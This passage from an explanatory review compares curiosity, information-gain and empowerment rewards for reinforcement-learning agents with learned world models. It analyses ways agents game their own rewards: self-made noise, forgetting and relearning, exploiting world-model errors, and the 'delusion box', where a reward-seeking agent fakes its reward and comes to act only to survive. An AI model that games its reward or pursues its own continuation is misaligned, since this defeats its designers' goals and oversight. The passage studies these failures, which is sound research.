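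Part of the 9-point difference could also come from how the predictors were trained. In the later study, each of disagreement's five predictors trained on its own resample of the data, while those for conditional information gain all trained on the same data. *CIG* trained the ensemble in the same way for both rewards, so it is the cleaner test of the formula.

Noise alone cannot explain the reversal, because conditional information gain also beat disagreement on several tasks without noise. But noise does limit how far the newer ranking applies, since Keller and colleagues did not test a noisy TV or any other added distraction. RND is near the top of their list, but it hardly ever succeeded in the noisy grid worlds of *CIG*.

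In the zero-shot tests on 25 control tasks, conditional information gain was among the best rewards, along with disagreement and Never Give Up, so the ranking did not reverse everywhere. The results suggest that conditional information gain is better at reaching new places when exploration is difficult, but that this advantage has not yet led to better learning of later tasks. To settle the question, researchers would have to use the same ensemble for both rewards and score the same runs on both coverage and later control.

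The two studies also conflict on whether multiplying two kinds of novelty helps. Never Give Up did well in one study, but in the other, multiplying E3B's episodic reward by disagreement often did worse than using disagreement alone. This may be partly because the lifelong factor in Never Give Up never falls below 1, so a familiar place keeps its episodic reward, whereas the other product disappears wherever the ensemble agrees.

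### Curiosity combined with control

If curiosity leads an agent into danger and empowerment keeps it near its starting point, combining them might work better than using either alone. Mantiuk and colleagues tested this in grid worlds with lava, which kills the agent, and ice, on which it slips at random. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a narrow gap beside the lava to reach the rest of the world.

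The first agent kept its model in a table. Over 10,000 steps, the version rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often slid from the ice into the lava. It kept returning to the ice because the reward formula gives more for repeat visits there. After two visits to an ordinary cell, a third changes the model's prediction by less than a thousandth of a bit. If the agent has slipped in two different directions on its first two visits to an icy cell, a third changes the prediction by 0.08 bits. The reward eventually fades, but learning the odds takes many slips, each of which could be fatal.

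The version rewarded for empowerment never left the starting position, because it had no reason to leave the first cell it understood. It measured empowerment one step ahead and had three actions: move forward, turn left or turn right. Once it had learned what these actions did in an ordinary cell, its empowerment there was at most $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, wherever the cell was. In an unfamiliar cell, the untrained model predicted the same outcomes for every action, so empowerment appeared to be zero.

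Adding the information gain and empowerment rewards together gave the best ratio of discoveries to deaths. Information gain led the agent to explore most of the world, and empowerment led it to avoid the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there.

The second agent used DreamerV3 with images and explored for 1 million steps. With empowerment, it now covered the whole starting room but still did not go through the gap. Combining the rewards had a similar but smaller benefit.

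Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer agents in simpler worlds that were either predictable or random, and either safe or dangerous. Afterwards, the agents had to earn a task reward in new layouts. Novelty and information gain prepared them better for predictable worlds, and empowerment for random ones. The combined rewards were generally as good as or better than each reward alone.

The agents' behaviour fits these results. In predictable worlds, empowerment kept the agent in an area far from walls and lava. In random worlds, the empowerment agent had to keep moving to stay in control, so it saw more. The novelty agent, which was rewarded for rare latent states, saw the least variety. Its latent states changed a little as the world model trained, so familiar views kept looking new to it.

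In a safe world with randomly moving walls, the information-gain agent watched the walls and rarely reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that information gain often confuses the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. But this agent's reward was the divergence of the latent posterior from the prior, so the result is evidence against that reward, not against information gain on the model's parameters.

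These worlds are tiny, and the researchers combined the rewards without tuning their relative weights. Keller and colleagues did not include a sum of curiosity and empowerment among their 24 rewards, so their results don't show whether the combination would also help in a game as complex as Craftax.

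## What the failures show about rewards set by an agent's own model

A score in a video game depends only on what happens in the game. A curiosity reward also depends on what the agent's model has learned so far, and the agent's own actions determine what the model learns next. Kim and colleagues make this explicit by describing the agent's situation as a triple $(s, H, \theta)$. Here $s$ is the state of the world itself (not a latent state), $H$ is the history of everything the agent has done and seen, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of its model. A single action changes all three:

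$$s' \sim P(s, a), \qquad H' = H \cup \{a, s'\}, \qquad \theta' = \mathrm{train}(H', \theta)$$

The reward depends on the whole triple. Designers hope the agent will increase the reward by finding data that improve $\theta$, but the agent can also increase it in at least five ways that teach the model nothing useful.

| Way to raise the reward | Evidence | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Find or create noise | Observed | Reward learning instead of error |
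| Stay where the model cannot fit the data | Observed, though hard to tell from noise | Reward progress; use a larger model |
| Forget and relearn | Possible in theory; a related effect observed | Keep training on old experience |
| Stretch the latent space | Accidental drift observed | Stopped gradients, normalised rewards |
| Reach imagined latents that no real observation produces | Related errors observed in agents with a task | Short rollouts, new real data |

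### Noise that the agent makes itself

The noisy-TV experiments gave agents a source of noise, but Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) found in *PROWL* that an agent can also make its own. Their world model is a video generator with about 1.3 billion parameters, adapted to *Minecraft* with recordings of human players. They trained a policy to find the model's mistakes, starting from a network that imitates human play. The policy's reward was mainly the error in the predicted latents and motion, minus $c$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the imitation network.

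With $c = 0.5$, the policy learned to swing the camera rapidly, and late in training its camera moved about twice as fast as under stronger penalties. Prediction error on the stored trajectories stayed high, whereas with stronger penalties it rose and then fell as the model learned. The other policies discovered 27 combinations of actions that were missing from both the human recordings and the human-like network's play, but the camera-swinging policy contributed to none of them.

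Güzel and colleagues ran each setting only once. They describe the camera movements as technically learnable, so the movements were not pure noise. But at this stage they trained only about 280 million of the model's parameters, which may have been too few to learn them.

### Patterns that the model cannot learn

According to Kim and colleagues, prediction error is a good stand-in for future learning only if the model can fit the data and training steadily improves it. Ensemble disagreement instead requires a single best model on which all the networks converge.

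Suppose door T showed its 16 pictures in a fixed order, and each of five networks could learn what comes next for only eight of them. If the networks learned different sets of eight, their predictions would keep differing however long the agent watched. Stopping gradients or normalising the reward would not help, because the disagreement would come from real differences in what the networks had learned. A reward for learning progress would fade, but the agent would then leave with half the pattern unlearned.

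### Forgetting and learning again

Progress rewards that test the model only on the latest observation let an agent gain reward by relearning what its model has forgotten. Kim and colleagues' ideal reward, which uses a fixed set of test situations, discourages this. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 0.94 at door U and regaining it ten steps later lowers the agent's discounted return by about 0.09, because the later gain is discounted more.

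The exploration of scanned buildings described earlier comes close to this. When the model's reconstruction held only the last 64 frames, agents wandered near the start, probably because places dropped from the reconstruction counted as new again. However, the researchers had set that memory limit. The argument that an agent could cause such forgetting itself rests on the formulas.

Two common design choices make an agent less likely to earn reward by altering its own model. Dreamer-style agents keep training on stored experience, which limits forgetting. They also hold the model's parameters fixed during an imagined rollout, so a policy trained on such rollouts cannot plan to change them.

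*PROWL*'s score includes a term that is higher for stored trajectories on which the model has got worse. This is sensible for choosing what the model practises, but as a reward it could encourage the policy to damage the model. That would be hard for the policy to exploit, because a newly collected trajectory has no earlier score for comparison. Half of the training data also came from human recordings, and in the version that Güzel and colleagues checked for forgetting, the error on unseen recordings of the original task fell by 5.6%.

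### Stretching the latent space

If the encoder were trained to increase the reward, it could do so by moving all the latent states further apart. Most designs block this directly. Keller and colleagues, for example, keep the rewards' gradients out of the world model. Khanzada and Kwon also stop gradients from their ensemble, so that disagreement reflects uncertainty rather than changes to the latent space. Güzel and colleagues freeze the encoder. They also express each error in standard deviations from the average of the stored trajectories, which cancels a uniform stretch of the latent space but would not cancel one that affected only the states near a television.

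A Dreamer-style agent can still influence its own reward indirectly, because its encoder trains on data that the policy collects. The novelty-seeking agent that Mantiuk and colleagues tested was rewarded for familiar views because its latent states drifted during training. This drift was accidental, and to learn to cause it, a policy would have to learn which experiences would change the encoder many updates later. Rollouts of about 15 steps contain almost no information about that.

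### Latents that exist only in imagination

*World Models* (2018) justified training a policy inside a learned model by pointing out that the agent "only sees what the world model lets it see". For the same reason, the agent cannot detect the model's mistakes while training there.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often planners exploit such mistakes. A planner improves its plan over several rounds, using the world model to score each version. The paper calls the outcome adversarial if an intermediate plan would have solved the problem but the final one fails. In these cases, further optimisation improved the plan's score in the model but made the plan worse in reality. In one comparison, the share of solvable problems that ended this way ranged from 7% to 52%. Limiting actions to the range in the training data prevented only some of these failures.

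*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. It also derives a "safe horizon", a planning length within which an agent can avoid a more loosely defined form of exploitation.

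Both papers concern agents with a task. For curious agents, errors in imagined rollouts can raise or lower the reward. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-style models on four simulated movement tasks, generated imagined rollouts of 50 steps, and then ran the same actions in the simulator. The error in the predicted body positions grew during the rollouts, but disagreement among five networks did not track it. After an unfamiliar start, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar situations.

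The researchers attribute this to a drift towards familiar states, like the one in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, although they describe their visual evidence for it as an observation and not a definitive finding. If an agent seeking disagreement imagined taking actions that lead to an unfamiliar state, the model could then predict that they lead to a familiar one.

The opposite error can occur when the policy finds an imagined latent state that no real observation would produce. The networks train only on states inferred from real experience, so their disagreement about this one may stay high. The correction has to come from the world model, which can learn to predict the real outcome when the agent tries the imagined plan and something else happens. Rollouts then stop reaching the impossible state.

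### The dark room

An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise should have the opposite problem. In the hall with four doors, it would open door K forever. The same objection applies to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things act to minimise surprise, in the sense of surprisal. Critics ask why, if this is true, animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its senses. A dark room minimises $H(s)$, the entropy of the sensory input, but the free-energy principle concerns $H(s \mid m)$, the average surprise under the agent's model $m$. An animal whose model predicts light, food and company would find the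 room very surprising and leave. Animals that live in caves have evolved models that predict darkness.

Thornton worries that this makes the principle true by definition. If an animal's model can contain any expectations at all, whatever the animal does counts as avoiding surprise. Without such expectations, the principle makes a real prediction, but the prediction is false. Clark agrees that the principle may be too accommodating. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as a cluster of related problems, including whether the theory has empirical content and whether it can explain exploration. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* likewise separates the question of why an animal would leave a dark room from that of why it would look for new things. Friston's reply mainly answers the first question.

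For an agent with a learned world model, the reply also depends on expectations that learning cannot erase. Suppose the model starts as if it had seen 99 light observations and one dark one, and updates by counting. The first step in a dark room has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. The surprisal of the next step falls to 1 bit after 100 dark steps and to 0.14 bits after 1,000. If the world outside always contains some unpredictable events, a patient agent would accept the early surprise and stay in the dark. Evolution supplies the lasting expectations in Friston and colleagues' account, but the designer of an artificial agent has to supply them, usually as fixed preferences.

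The choice of preferences then matters a great deal. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's active-inference agent, whose only preference was not to run out of energy, settled near one food source. An agent seeking empowerment behaved similarly, but an agent rewarded for varied future actions travelled between the two sources.

### The delusion box

Avoiding surprise would be easier still for an agent that could choose what it sees. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also writes a small program $d_t$ for the box. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

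$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the program changes nothing. Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of ideal agents, with unlimited computing power, would use the box to deceive themselves.

A reward-seeking agent would use the box, because its reward is part of what it observes. It can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box, it starts using the box at the latest when its confidence that the box exists exceeds $1/(2 - \bar r)$. For an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 67%. A goal-seeking agent would program the box to show the observations that count as success, if that is quicker than obtaining them without the box. A prediction-seeking agent would build its own dark room by programming the box to show a sequence it can predict.

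A knowledge-seeking agent gains by ruling out possible worlds. Because it wrote the box's program, it can learn at most that the box works from the output. To rule out the remaining worlds, it needs observations from outside, which the box would block. Ring and Orseau conclude that an ideal knowledge-seeker would not consistently use the box.

They argue for these points but don't fully prove them, and the last one depends on the kind of agent. Their knowledge-seeker is Orseau's early version, which looks for improbable observations. If the box could toss coins, this agent would keep seeking the random results, as in the noisy-television problem, whereas the later version would ignore them.

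A neural network is also far from an ideal reasoner, so a box could produce a sequence that follows a fixed rule but looks random to the network. An agent rewarded for prediction error would then have a reason to use the box. The camera-swinging policy in *PROWL* similarly used ordinary actions to change its own input until the model could no longer predict it accurately.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. The box already provides maximum reward, so the agent only has to remain able to use it. The knowledge-seeking agent still explores, but more cautiously.

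One proposed remedy defines the agent's goal in terms of its world model rather than its observations, so that a faked observation would not satisfy the goal. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this idea but acknowledges that it requires an accurate model. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

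### Does an ideal agent seek empowerment anyway?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, a theoretical paper from 2025, argues that an ideal reward-seeking agent already has an empowerment objective. If so, leaving empowerment out of the reward would not avoid its problems.

The argument concerns Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy and $\zeta$ the agent's prediction of what it will do. In the paper's version, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

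$$Q(h, a) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)}$$

where $Q$ is the expected return after history $h$. On average, the second part is a divergence between $\pi^*$ and $\zeta$. The paper then writes a lower bound on empowerment as

$$\text{bound} = I(\text{actions}; \text{future}) - \sum_i D_{KL}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)$$

As the agent learns, the divergence goes to zero. The paper concludes that the agent maximises empowerment.

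This does not follow, because the mutual information can be small even when the divergence is zero and the bound equals it. Suppose the highest reward is in a dead end with no buttons. An optimal agent stays there and learns to predict itself perfectly, so the divergence is zero, but the agent has no control over anything. The paper also counts the agent's future history as the outcome. That history includes the actions themselves, so even buttons that do nothing would appear to offer control.

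The extra term is also optional, since the paper notes that setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back the original Self-AIXI. Because the agent's performance converges to AIXI's, the task reward ultimately determines what counts as success. Such an agent may still gather power as a means to reward, as Turner and colleagues' theorems suggest, but the paper does not show that it would seek control for its own sake.

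### Rewards that fade and rewards that last

The harm a bad reward can do depends partly on whether the reward ever runs out. The table shows what each reward would favour in the hall after the agent has learned everything it can.

| Reward | Best door in the long run | Reward per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | None | Approaches 0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | None | Approaches 0 if the networks converge |
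| Surprisal | T | 4 bits |
| Divergence of latent posterior from prior | T | 4 bits if the latent stores the picture |
| Empowerment | P | 2 bits |

If the reward fades, the agent can waste only a limited amount of time in each trap. Sekar and colleagues rely on this in Plan2Explore, where visiting a state and training on it reduces the reward for returning. But the agent eventually has no reason to do anything, and its policy can deteriorate, as the curious *Mario* player's did. A lasting reward avoids this problem and suits empowerment, because control stays useful after the agent has understood it. However, if a lasting reward measures the wrong thing, the agent can pursue that thing forever.

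A fading reward does not guarantee that the agent learns anything useful first. Suppose the hall also contains a book of 1,024 pages, and each page always shows the same one of the 16 pictures. If the agent is initially as uncertain about each page as about an unfamiliar door, it can gain 3 bits per page, or 3,072 bits from the whole book, compared with 18 bits from all four doors together. An ideal knowledge-seeker would gain almost all its information from the book, even if nothing in it were ever useful.

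### Bad estimates or the wrong target?

These failures may occur because agents measure their own uncertainty badly, in which case better estimates would solve the problem. Or they may occur because any target defined inside a model can diverge from what the designers wanted. We can distinguish between these explanations by asking which failures would remain if every quantity were computed exactly.

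An agent seeking exact information gain soon leaves a television, so real ensembles waste time there because of estimation errors. Forgetting is also an estimation error, because an exact Bayesian learner never loses evidence. But prediction error is still 4 bits at door T even when measured perfectly, so the fault there is in the choice of reward. The book and the useless dial with 1,024 positions would also attract agents with perfect estimates, and a perfect predictor rewarded for avoiding surprise would still prefer a dark room.

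Imagined latents are harder to classify. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) supports the first reading. It argues that existing methods derive uncertainty from the model's prediction, so their estimates stay low even for things the model has never experienced. Its alternative learns a level of doubt from experience, which accumulates over an imagined rollout. In tests with four world models, this method detected changes in the world and drifting rollouts that 17 existing measures mostly missed. Berger and colleagues suspect that the fault is in the latent dynamics, so better estimates alone will not be enough. Once a rollout has drifted to a familiar state, low uncertainty about the next step is correct, but the agent would actually be in a different state. Doubt accumulated earlier in the rollout could address part of this problem.

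But an accurate estimate of uncertainty may become less reliable when it is used as a reward. The lucid agent uses its estimate to discount uncertain imagined steps, whereas a curious agent would seek those steps out. Its policy would then tend to find places where the estimate is too high, much as the planners found errors in their models.

The first reading explains much of the trouble with noise, but the second explains the failures that would remain in a perfect learner. The remedies for those failures all bring in information from outside the model, with designers choosing which variables count as outcomes, giving the agent lasting preferences or keeping it close to human behaviour.

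*PROWL* uses a penalty to keep its policy close to human play. With a moderate penalty of $c = 1$, latent prediction error on three new tasks was about 2.5% lower after training on the policy's discoveries than after the same amount of training on the human-like network's play. A stronger penalty of $c = 1.5$ kept the policy closer to human play, but the policy found fewer new combinations of actions.
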